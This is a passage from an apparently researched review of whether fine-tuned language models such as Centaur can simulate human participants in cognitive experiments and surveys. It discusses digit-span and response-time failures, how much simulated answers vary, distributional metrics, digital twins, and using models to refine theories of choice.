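A simulator can also fail when a researcher changes an experiment in a way that obviously affects people. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) report that Centaur showed "wildly implausible behaviour" when they made simple changes to experiments or gave it absurd instructions. They attribute this to Centaur lacking the most basic limits of human cognition.

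One of their tests was digit span, in which a participant reads or hears a list of digits and repeats it. Bowers said that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, according to a passage from O'Grady's *Science* article, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). Peters's *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18* (2025), which summarises the second version of the preprint, reports perfect recall of lists of up to 64 digits. Both figures far exceed the seven or so digits that people can usually recall. They may come from different versions of the test, or one may be the longest list Centaur ever recalled and the other the longest it recalled reliably.

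This happens because people can no longer see the list when they start to answer, whereas the transcript given to a model still contains it. Oh and Linzen (2026) give this near-perfect short-term memory for earlier text as one reason why language models' predictions are increasingly unlike people's. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares many language models with people, found that models repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly and people 33%. People did better at repeating three-digit lists backwards, scoring 96% to the models' 61%. According to the paper, these scores do not measure memory capacity, because the digits were still in the models' input.

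That caution applies to Centaur too, since a person with the list in front of them could also copy out 64 digits. But a simulator is supposed to reproduce what participants do in the experiment, where they cannot see the list as they recall it. Centaur can learn from its training data that people make mistakes on lists of the usual lengths, but the test shows that it did not learn a limit that carries over to longer lists.

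Peters reports that Centaur either remembered a whole list or lost all of it, whereas people usually get part of a long list right. Limiting the length of list Centaur can remember would therefore not be enough to fix the simulation, because its errors on longer lists would still be unlike people's.

Bowers also told O'Grady that Centaur could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond. People need well over 100 milliseconds for even the simplest reaction. The 1 millisecond is a number the model generated as text, not the time the computer took, and nothing in the model ties it to the speed of nerves and muscles.

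Binz and colleagues had more success with response times using a different method, which predicted how long real participants took from the entropy of Centaur's forecasts. Across nearly 4 million response times, their statistical model explained 87% of the variance with Centaur's entropies and 75% with Llama's. The 87% includes variance explained by stable differences between groups in the data, such as some participants being slower than others, so the entropies alone explain less. A model's forecasts can therefore help predict human response times even if the model produces impossible times when it has to generate them.

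Such failures matter most when a researcher uses simulations to search for a new design. A researcher looking for the largest effect will tend to try longer lists, higher stakes or stranger instructions than anyone has used before. Oh and Gobet note that nobody has tested whether models like Centaur extrapolate reliably to outcomes more extreme than those in Psych-101. The researcher could therefore select the designs where the simulation is least realistic.

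### Short sessions and free goals

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that models like Centaur generate data that are often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but that researchers must keep checking them against new human data. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to tell the two apart in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. Two of the four authors, Rmus and Griffiths, had also worked on Centaur.

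Researchers ran Centaur on three tasks: short versions of the card-sorting test and the four-deck Iowa gambling task, and a task in which players pay to uncover information before making a judgement. They compared features of how each session unfolded, such as how often a player stayed with a deck after a win or switched after a loss, rather than final scores. For each feature, they measured the difference between the model's average and the human average in standard deviations. Averaged over features and tasks, the difference was 0.44 for Centaur, 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

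Rmus and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the sessions of 97 people from those of eight other models. It classified 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, and at most 20% for the three general-purpose models. Training on human choices therefore makes simulated behaviour more human-like than asking a capable assistant to play. But the classifier was not trained on Centaur's sessions, so it could not learn to detect mistakes that only Centaur makes. The sessions also had at most ten trials, which leaves little time for small errors to build up and can't show whether a simulated participant would respond to a change on trial 50.

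They then tried to train the missing patterns in directly. In addition to the usual loss on each choice, they penalised a model when the features of a simulated session differed from the human average:

loss = NLL + λ Σ_k w_k ((f_k − μ_k)/σ_k)².

Here f_k is a feature of the simulated session, such as the rate of staying after a win, μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation among people, and λ and the w_k set the weights. Training with this penalty cut the average distance from people to 0.22, compared with 0.40 for models trained only on individual choices from the same task. The classifier labelled 66% of the sessions as human. On a task the models had not trained on, it labelled 20% as human, well below Centaur's 44%. The penalty also pulls every session towards the same average, so it does not train a model to reproduce the differences between people.

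*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, in which players choose their own goals instead of having the experimenter set them, as in most experiments. They play apprentice alchemists with six potions to brew, each of which needs two or four ingredients in the right order. On each trial, they pick a potion, try a recipe, and learn whether it worked. After a short practice, they have 144 trials to use as they like, followed by an unannounced test on all the potions, and they are not paid for learning the recipes.

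Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five language models. These are the averages for people, Centaur and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general-purpose model whose choice of goals was closest to people's:

| Measure | People | Centaur | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes during free play | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Correct recipes in the test | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
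| Share of choices for two-ingredient potions | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Chance of picking the same potion again | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Complete cycles through the six potions | 1.98 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Trials of recipes in systematic order | 13.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

(The test scores are for the six potions available during free play.)

Centaur matched people's average preference for easy potions but little else about how they played. Its test score is what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six, while people typically knew about four. Forgetting can't explain the low score, because a working recipe stays in the transcript once the model has found it. People also tended to stay with a potion while they worked out its recipe, trying the ingredients in order, and later cycled through the potions they had mastered. Centaur moved on sooner and searched less systematically. The results were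 similar when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words.

They also checked whether each simulated player resembled any real person, by measuring its distance from the nearest human across the measures of goal choice. For all five models, this distance was larger than the usual distance between a person and their nearest human neighbour. So simulating the various kinds of player in the wrong proportions does not fully explain why Centaur's averages differed from people's.

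The sampling temperature had a large effect on how often Centaur picked the same potion again. It did so 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 99% of the time at temperature 0, and neither rate was close to the human rate of 54%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer. If repeating has a probability of 35% and the other five potions have 13% each, repeating is the most likely choice on every trial. At temperature 1, Centaur often gave an answer that was not among the options, and Molinaro and colleagues had to ask again. Asking again leaves the relative odds of the valid options unchanged, but the invalid answers suggest that the task was unlike those the model was trained on.

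Centaur looked much more human than Gemini in the tests by Rmus and colleagues, but in the potion game Gemini's choices of goals were much closer to people's than Centaur's were. The two studies differ in length, in how similar the tasks are to Centaur's training data, and in what they measure, so it is impossible to tell which difference explains the opposite results. Running the potion game for only ten trials, or the Iowa gambling task for a hundred, would separate the effect of length from the effects of the other two differences.

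### What a decisive test would measure

The right statistic depends on what the simulation is for. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out that a simulator used to choose between theories only has to reproduce the patterns on which those theories differ. In a study of exploration, it would have to reproduce the horizon effect, but an unrealistic memory for digits might not matter. Researchers should specify the statistic before running the simulation, because with enough statistics, almost any simulator will match people on some and fail on others.

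The human data should come from the same experiment that the model receives. Orr and colleagues note that nobody has yet given people the text-only versions that Centaur reads. Until someone does, a difference between Centaur and people could come from the transcription. People who read "You press C and get –8 points" may behave differently from people who watch a slot machine on a screen. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues addressed this by connecting a newer general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, to the graphical version, and their conclusions held. Centaur accepts only text, so a matched comparison would require giving people the text version.

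Differences between groups of human participants also show how closely a simulator should match them. If a researcher splits 200 people at random into two groups, the groups will differ slightly in their average horizon effect, in its spread, and in how it changes over the session. A perfect simulator would differ from either group by about as much. This difference is a better standard than a fixed margin such as 3 points, and it can be used for the whole distribution as well as the mean.

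Researchers should simulate many more than 32 sessions, since each run takes only computing time. If a tenth of all runs never respond to a reversal, a set of 32 will contain about three of them, but could easily contain anywhere from one to six. With 400 runs, a researcher could estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points. Running the unmodified base model and a small cognitive model in the same way would show how much of Centaur's success or failure comes from its training on human choices.

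It would also help to vary when the model takes over. In the reversal task, a researcher could give Centaur a real participant's first 40 trials, let it play the remaining 60 alone, and compare these sessions with ones it played from the start. If Centaur responds to the swap after a human beginning but not after its own, the problem is in the histories it creates. If it doesn't respond in either case, it is making too little use of the payoffs.

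## Simulated survey answers for groups and for individuals

In most surveys, respondents answer each question once and no payoff follows, so a simulator's errors have little chance to build up as they do in a long experiment. But the prompt usually contains nothing the person has said or done before. The model has to predict answers from a short description, and people who fit the same description often disagree.

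An example prompt in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who has never married, is somewhat liberal and lives in a household of six. She reads about Emily, whose parents are factory workers and who will attend a highly ranked private university without going into debt. The model must then predict how likely she would be to recommend history, on a scale from 1 to 6. A researcher can sample one answer, or take the model's probability for each of the six digits and rescale these to add up to 1.

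Reading each option's probability from its first token requires every option to begin with a different token. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) gives the example of "Don", which is enough to identify Donald Trump as the answer. Many companies that sell access to models reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so the probability of an unlikely option may be missing.

To build a silicon sample, the researcher repeats this for many descriptions, often copied from real respondents so that the mix of ages, incomes and political views is realistic. Argyle and colleagues popularized the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) describes how they gave a language model backstories based on the demographic details of real survey participants. This let them compare the simulated answers with the participants' own.

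### Too little disagreement

In the best-known early criticism, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers came close to the survey averages but varied less than people's. The relationships between respondents' characteristics and their answers were also often wrong, and sometimes reversed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an extreme case of low variation from a 2024 study by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, in which, on several nuanced questions, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer nearly every time.

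Variation among answers has two sources: people with the same description disagree, and people with different descriptions differ on average. The total variance is the sum of the two:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]),

where Y is the answer and X the description. Suppose descriptions account for 10% of the variance in people's answers. A model that always gives the average answer for a description keeps only that 10%, so its standard deviation is √0.1, or 32%, of the human one. If the model also doubles the differences between descriptions, the variance between them quadruples, and the standard deviation rises to 63% of the human value. The overall spread then looks much better, but only because the model exaggerates how much groups differ. Its simulated people still never disagree with anyone who shares their description.

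Simulated answers from recent models still vary less than people's. *BehaviorBench* compares the spread of simulated and human responses across nine tasks, including economic games and a personality questionnaire. Among the general-purpose models that ranked near the top, the standard deviation of simulated responses was 0.53 to 0.70 times the human one. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, was at the bottom of that range, even though its averages were the closest to people's. Centaur's ratio was 0.93. A researcher who used the general-purpose models to plan a study would recruit too few people, because the number needed to detect a given difference in averages is proportional to the variance. The plan would call for only 28% to 49% of the participants required.

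Some post-trained models also appear to exaggerate differences between groups. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used three base models and their post-trained versions to simulate interviews about economic opinions. The distances between the answers of six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, were about twice as large as in the human data for the post-trained models, and about 70% as large for the base models.

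Some of that doubling follows from the lack of disagreement within groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, the groups differ by 10 points. A model that always gives each group's majority answer makes them differ by 100 points. Stereotyped groups and missing variation can therefore be the same error.

A model can match people's average answer without matching how their answers are distributed. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packets bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that ignored the condition and returned the pooled answers of everyone in the study. Some models with accurate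 averages were further from the human distribution than the baseline was.

### Training on survey answers

A researcher can train a model to predict the whole distribution of answers in a group. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, did this with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution. One question asks how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a less qualified man. The prompt names one trait, such as living in the South of the United States, and the model gives a probability to each option. Training reduces

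loss = E_{q,g} [ Σ_a p_H(a | q, g) ln( p_H(a | q, g) / p_θ(a | q, g) ) ],

where p_H is the share of group g that chose answer a to question q, and p_θ is the model's forecast. This is the error part of the NLL, without the entropy, so training on a group's percentages has the same optimum as training on its members' answers one at a time. The main practical difference is how the data are weighted: each group counts equally here, however many people it contains.

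Kolluri and colleagues trained two models, both called Socrates, on individual answers. One is built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the other on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Their dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people in 210 experiments on American samples, in political science, economics, psychology and related fields. Each prompt contains a full demographic profile, what the person read or saw in their experimental condition, and a question. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that person's answer.

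Both groups of researchers score results with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If half of all people choose the lowest answer and half the highest, a model that puts everyone in the middle has the right average but a distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the distances; lower is better. The last column shows how far apart two samples of people would be by chance, estimated by resampling the human answers.

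| Test | Equal probabilities | Before training | After training | Resampled humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, same survey panel (Suh and colleagues, Llama 3 70B) | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| A different survey (Suh and colleagues, Llama 3 70B) | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| New experiments (Kolluri and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| New questions in known experiments (Kolluri and colleagues, Llama 3 8B) | 0.165 | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
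| New conditions in known experiments (Kolluri and colleagues, Llama 3 8B) | 0.180 | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.090 |

Training helped in every test. Before training, the models Kolluri and colleagues used did no better than giving every option the same probability. On new experiments, the trained Qwen model did better than the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.174. Suh and colleagues trained models on Pew Research Center surveys and tested them on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, so the gain does not depend on one pollster's way of asking questions. Their trained models are still about three times as far from the human answers as a second human sample would be.

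The gains also extend to groups not in the training data. SubPOP's training set has no age groups, yet the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 0.185 to 0.096 for people aged 18 to 29. Across the unseen age groups, training closed 45% of the gap between the untrained model and a second human sample, compared with 47% for the groups in the training set.

A model could improve in this way by learning how Americans in general answer, without using the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues tested for this by naming the wrong group in the prompt. People with neighbouring levels of education give more similar answers than people with distant ones. Similarly, the trained model's forecasts fit a group worse the further the education level in the prompt was from the true one, although its training had included only two of the six levels. The untrained model's forecasts did not show this pattern.

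More training data would probably improve predictions, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP's training set produced 72% to 78% of the improvement gained from the full set. Extrapolating this trend, Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

The best result in the table, for new conditions in known experiments, is also the hardest to interpret because the model had already trained on answers to the same question from people in the other conditions. Most experimental treatments shift answers only slightly, so a model could do well by repeating the distribution it had learned and ignoring the new treatment. Comparing the model with the pooled baseline that Moon and colleagues used would show how much of the gain this explains, but Kolluri and colleagues compare it only with its untrained version and with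 a baseline that gives every answer equal probability.

Their human benchmark is also puzzling. SocSci210 has an average of about 480 answers per question and condition, so resampling should shift the share of people who say yes by about 2 percentage points, or 0.02. The reported benchmarks are between 0.086 and 0.125, which would be typical with roughly ten to twenty answers. The trained model beat the benchmark on new conditions, but this is therefore not evidence of a near-perfect match. A perfect simulator that drew one answer for each respondent would usually do slightly worse than the benchmark, because its answers would add their own random error.

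Fine-tuning fixed the shortage of variation in simulated answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of answers in the test studies was 0.192 for people, 0.154 for GPT-4o and 0.195 for the Llama version of Socrates. However, Kolluri and colleagues sampled from Socrates at a temperature of 0.6, which usually narrows the spread, so at temperature 1 its answers would probably vary more than people's.

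### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A researcher can get a distribution of answers from a model by reading its token probabilities, by sampling answers repeatedly and counting them, or by asking it to write down the percentages. For questions with lettered options, the first two methods should agree at temperature 1, since sampling draws from the token probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) confirms that they match closely on questions from the World Values Survey, and reading the probabilities takes much less computing. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) points out that reading the probabilities does not work when respondents may tick several boxes. The chances of ticking each box then need not add up to 1, and the first token does not show how many boxes a person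 ticks.

The percentages a model writes down can be very different from its token probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first gave a model the probability of heads for a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were often far from those given in the prompt. The model was much more accurate when it stated the probabilities or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

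They then tested five post-trained models on political opinions, on values in different countries, and on which books people would like to read. The score is the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. These are the averages for the three models that they tested in all of the ways (lower is better):

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Token probabilities with adjusted temperature |
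|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

The raw token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option the same probability, which scores 0.363. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so much of that error came from overconfidence. The same adjustment hardly helped Llama, whose probabilities must have been wrong in some other way.

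Meister and colleagues measure a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", the percentage by which a model's error grows when it writes out 30 answers instead of stating percentages. The gap is 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of it is unavoidable, because 30 answers can't match a set of percentages exactly, and even a perfect sampler would have an error of 0.115. If that error is independent of the 0.229 error in GPT-4's stated percentages, drawing perfectly from those percentages would give an error of √(0.229² + 0.115²), or 0.256, which is 12% higher. Sampling noise could therefore account for over half of GPT-4's gap, but only about a quarter of Claude's.

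When a model writes 30 answers in one go, it can balance later answers against earlier ones, which it cannot do when each simulated respondent answers separately. Token probabilities are therefore the better guide to separate answers, and by that measure the gap is much larger.

Newer models show the same gap. *BehaviorBench* had models simulate individual people from their demographics, answering a personality questionnaire on a five-point scale, and separately asked the models to state the distribution of answers. Claude Opus 5's Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.73 when simulating and 0.36 when stating the distribution. The distances were 0.75 and 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.88 and 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated figures include some sampling noise, but resampling the human answers gives a distance of only 0.26, too little to explain the difference. However, several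 models, including Claude Opus 5, were more accurate when simulating if the task was to infer people's ages from their personality scores.

Centaur shows the opposite pattern. On the questionnaire, it scored 0.43 when simulating and 0.78 when stating percentages. Across all nine tasks, it ranked second among the models at simulating and last at stating percentages. This fits its training, which taught it to assign the right probability to each response but never to write about probabilities. A researcher who wants Centaur's estimate of a population's answers should read its token probabilities rather than ask it for percentages.

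Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the gap arises in post-training. They had each model answer as a person in free text, then used another model to sort the replies into the survey's categories. For the largest post-trained model, the total variation distance was 0.185 when it stated the percentages and 0.427 when it answered as individuals. For the base version, the distances were 0.223 and 0.274. The base model was clearly better at simulating individuals, but it still scored slightly worse than equal probabilities would have (0.271). It did better on the Wasserstein distance, so its wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

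Even when stating percentages, the best model, GPT-4, predicted groups' answers only slightly better than people did. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess how various groups would answer the same questions. The workers' average error was 0.250, and GPT-4's was 0.204. Pollsters would not publish a survey based on such guesses, so a slight improvement on them does not make a model accurate enough to replace a survey.

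### The right totals from the wrong people

Meister and colleagues suggest working around the gap by having the model state the percentages and an ordinary random number generator draw the answers. For a single question, the simulated totals are then as good as the stated percentages. With two questions, separate draws lose the relationship between the answers. Suppose half of all people support a tax, and the same half support a new railway. Drawing each answer separately from the correct percentages gives the right totals, but a quarter of the simulated people support both, a quarter support neither, and half support exactly one, which nobody in the real population does.

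To avoid this, a program can include each simulated person's earlier answers when it asks for the next distribution. The forecasts then have to be consistent with each other. For any two answers a and b,

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b).

Suppose a model is asked about a tax and then a railway, and predicts that 60% of people support the tax and 80% of those people also support the railway. This means 48% support both. If the questions are reversed and the model predicts that 50% support the railway and 70% of those people also support the tax, only 35% support both. The simulated population then depends on the order of the questions. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tests for this by reversing the order. It treats consistency and agreement with human answers as separate tests, and a model could pass one and fail the other. Even on single questions,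 the model's answer probabilities in that study differed from the shares of people giving those answers by up to 23.5 percentage points.

Totals can also hide errors about who gives which answer. Here are six real people's answers to one question, and two simulated samples:

| Person | Real answer | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aged 25) | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 (aged 28) | Yes | Yes | No |
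| 3 (aged 31) | No | No | Yes |
| 4 (aged 66) | Yes | No | No |
| 5 (aged 70) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 (aged 74) | No | No | Yes |

Three people say yes in every column, so both samples estimate overall support equally well, and you can't tell them apart by comparing totals. Sample A is right about four of the six people and has the right share of yes answers in each age group. Sample B is wrong about everyone and reverses the difference between young and old, so it would mislead anyone deciding which age group to campaign in. Neither sample is useful for predicting how person 4 will vote.

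Matching a published total is therefore weak evidence that a model is simulating respondents, since the model might be reproducing a result from its training data. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* cites a 2026 argument by Doudkin to this effect.

Training often seems to make a model better at matching a population's answers but worse at predicting individuals' answers. When Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, its distance from the human distributions in new experiments fell by 26%, but its accuracy on individual answers fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur ranks second of 20 models at matching distributions and 18th at predicting individuals.

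Much of this conflict comes from how accuracy is scored. Kolluri and colleagues imagine ten 42-year-old men who see the same question, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Their accuracy measure is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale. A model that draws its answers from the correct distribution differs from the man it is simulating by 0.92 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 54%. A model that always answers 1 is off by only 0.8 points on average and gets 60%, though only two of the ten men gave that answer. Measuring accuracy on sampled answers thus favors models that leave out the disagreement a silicon sample needs.

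The NLL does not have this flaw. In the example, forecasting the true shares scores 1.03 nats, while putting 90% on the middle answer and 5% on each of the others scores a worse 2.42. A researcher with access to the probabilities can use the same forecast for both purposes, drawing answers at random to simulate the population and taking the most likely answer to predict an individual. *BehaviorBench* scores the same outputs for populations and for individuals, so Centaur's low rank for individuals partly reflects how it was used.

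Researchers can also train a model specifically to predict individuals' answers. Kolluri and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, in which the model sees one person's answer alongside a different answer by someone else in the same condition, and learns to prefer the described person's answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy on new experiments to 74.0%, but its distance from the human distributions was 0.181, compared with 0.151 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also improve predictions for both groups and individuals. *BehaviorBench* fine-tuned two models on a broad mixture of games, questionnaires and research abstracts, which improved performance on distributions by 46% to 63% and on individuals by 4% to 12%.

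### Predicting a particular person

Many researchers give a model a persona, a description of the participant, to make its answers more human-like. Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps to predict individuals. Before each Psych-201 transcript, they put a short interview with the participant's real answers to questions such as "What is your age?" Depending on the study, the interview covered age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire responses. The change in predictive fit ranged from d = −0.02, a slight worsening, to d = 0.02. The result was the same in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

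This does not contradict the gains of Suh and colleagues, for two reasons. First, in Psych-201 the model also sees the participant's earlier choices, and a few dozen of these are better evidence of how patient or cautious the person is than their age. Second, a difference between groups can be important for describing a population but almost useless for predicting what its members will say. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes. A forecaster who knows each person's group has an average log loss of 0.688 nats, compared with 0.693 for one who doesn't.

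A person's answers to other questions are more informative than their demographics. In *BehaviorBench*, the best model correctly predicted 32% of answers to the personality questionnaire from demographics alone, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. The best score rose to 49% when models could see the person's other 49 answers. This is a favourable case because personality questionnaires measure the same few traits with many different questions.

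Some researchers build a copy of an individual person, often called a digital twin, from a long interview or a large set of survey answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two large tests. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people in depth, gave the interviews to a language model, and had the resulting copies answer the General Social Survey. The copies reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues (2025) built copies of 2,058 people and got a similar figure, 88%, for experiments in behavioural economics.

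Dividing a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency is fair, because nobody can predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks. But the resulting percentage overstates how much of the person's individuality the copy has captured. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers, and the most common answer to each question fits 60% of people. A copy that always gives the most common answer, and uses no information about the person, would score 0.60/0.80, or 75%. A copy that scored 85% would be right about 68% of the time, and only the eight points above 60% would come from knowing the individual. It is therefore more useful to compare the copy with the same model given no interview, or given someone else's.

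Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, made that comparison for behaviour in experiments. They could not use Psych-101 because it does not link participants across tasks. Instead, they recruited 601 Americans, 591 of whom agreed to the release of their data, and used twelve tasks, three in each of four categories: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, working out hidden structure, and dealing with other people. Each participant did the tasks from two categories, which usually took a little over half an hour.

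They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Psych-101, and then on the new data. The prompt described one task, showed what the participant did in it, and described a second task, in which the model had to predict the same person's choices. For participants it had not trained on, they compared three versions of the prompt (NLL, lower is better):

| Task to predict | Same person's earlier task | Another person's earlier task | No earlier task |
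|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Hidden structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Other people | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The comparison with another person's behaviour is more important because it keeps the length and format of the prompt the same. Including the behaviour of the person being predicted, rather than someone else's, improved the forecasts in all four categories by an average of 0.038 nats per choice, which raises the typical probability of the actual choice by about 4%. The improvement was 7% for choices about risks and delays and less than 1% for tasks about hidden structure. People's attitude to risk apparently carries over between tasks more than their way of sorting objects into categories does.

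These averages probably understate how much the earlier task helps at the start of the second task, because the earlier task adds less as the model receives more of the person's choices from the second. Asano and colleagues do not report the benefit trial by trial.

The benefit also depends on training on the same task. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the second round of training, the model still beat the version trained only on Psych-101 in nine of the twelve tasks, but the average improvement was only 0.006 nats. The model's simulated participants were also too alike. In the two-armed bandit, the model captured who tended to do better or worse, but its predicted scores varied less than the participants' actual scores.

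## What simulated participants can teach about people

Researchers hope to use these models in four ways, given here from least to most demanding. A psychologist can use a model's predictions to find predictable behaviour that a theory fails to account for. Simulated participants can also provide data for choosing between theories, or for piloting a study to improve it before people take part. Finally, researchers can use them to estimate an effect in people, such as how much a higher price reduces sales. If simulated participants vary less than real people, the model can still help find a theory's mistakes, but its estimates of effect sizes are unreliable.

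### Finding what a theory misses

Every theory of choice makes some wrong predictions. Many of these errors are unavoidable, because people are partly unpredictable, and the hard part is to find the ones that a better theory would not make. Scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020, uses an accurate but opaque model for this. One simple version compares the probabilities that the model and the theory gave to each response c:

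regret = ln p_model(c) − ln p_theory(c).

A large value means that the response was predictable but the theory did not predict it. If the model and the theory both gave the response a low probability, the response may just be noise.

Binz and colleagues applied the method to a task in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts. The experts were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable, and rated each product either positively or negatively. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' behaviour. Its explanation was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. As a computational model, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. However, it scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, against 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better), so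 it missed a lot of predictable behaviour.

They then inspected choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In the six examples that Binz and colleagues print, the best expert favours one product, the next two favour the other, and the fourth rates both the same. The rule goes with the majority, but all six choices followed the best expert. This is a reasonable thing to do. If the experts make independent errors, the probability that the majority is right is

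(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.51.

The evidence is almost evenly balanced, so a little extra trust in the best expert is enough to determine the choice. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert. The resulting two-parameter rule matched Centaur's fit, with a score of 71.7, and is still easy to understand.

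The new rule also changed the conclusion about people. The original study had favoured a strategy in which people weight every rating by the expert's reliability and add up the results. When the new rule was included among the candidates, the analysis gave a probability of 0.83 that the new rule was the most common strategy in the group.

Regret minimisation uses only one-step predictions on real transcripts, so it doesn't matter if the model simulates badly. The method can't reveal anything the model also misses. A response may also be predictable only from the person's earlier choices, so the theory may be missing a difference between people rather than a fact about how they use the ratings. Binz and colleagues emphasise that Centaur makes the method usable for small experiments like this one, which had fewer than 100 participants. Researchers previously needed a large dataset from the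 same experiment to train the opaque model. But this experiment was part of Psych-101, so it does not show how well the method works on experiments new to Centaur.

### Choosing between theories

In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, published in September 2026, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues used Centaur in place of participants throughout a search for new theories. The task was again to choose between two products, this time with up to five numerical ratings each. The search started from two standard heuristics. Take-The-Best checks the ratings from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that differs between the products. Tallying counts how many ratings favour each product. Each cycle of the search had four steps:

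- A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, designed one experiment for each of the two current theories, to separate it from its rival.
- Centaur completed each experiment as 25 synthetic participants, who made about 96 choices each.
- Both theories simulated the same experiments, and Gemini judged which theory the data favoured.
- Gemini rewrote the weaker theory, which took the form of a short computer program.

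After 25 cycles, Centaur had made about 120,000 choices in 50 experiments, which took roughly a day on one graphics processor. Both final theories recombine familiar ideas. In the search theory, people check ratings in order of reliability, and the relative size of a difference affects whether they stop. If they don't stop early, they add up all the ratings, weighted by reliability. In the contrast theory, one very large difference between the products can overshadow several small ones.

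Jagadish and colleagues tested the theories on ten experiments with people that had played no part in this search. For each pair of products, they compared the predicted and actual shares of people who chose product B. The last column of the table is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points:

| Theory | Source | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search theory | Search on Centaur | 0.021 | 14 |
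| Contrast theory | Search on Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Two other theories | Same search on people | 0.018 each | 13 |
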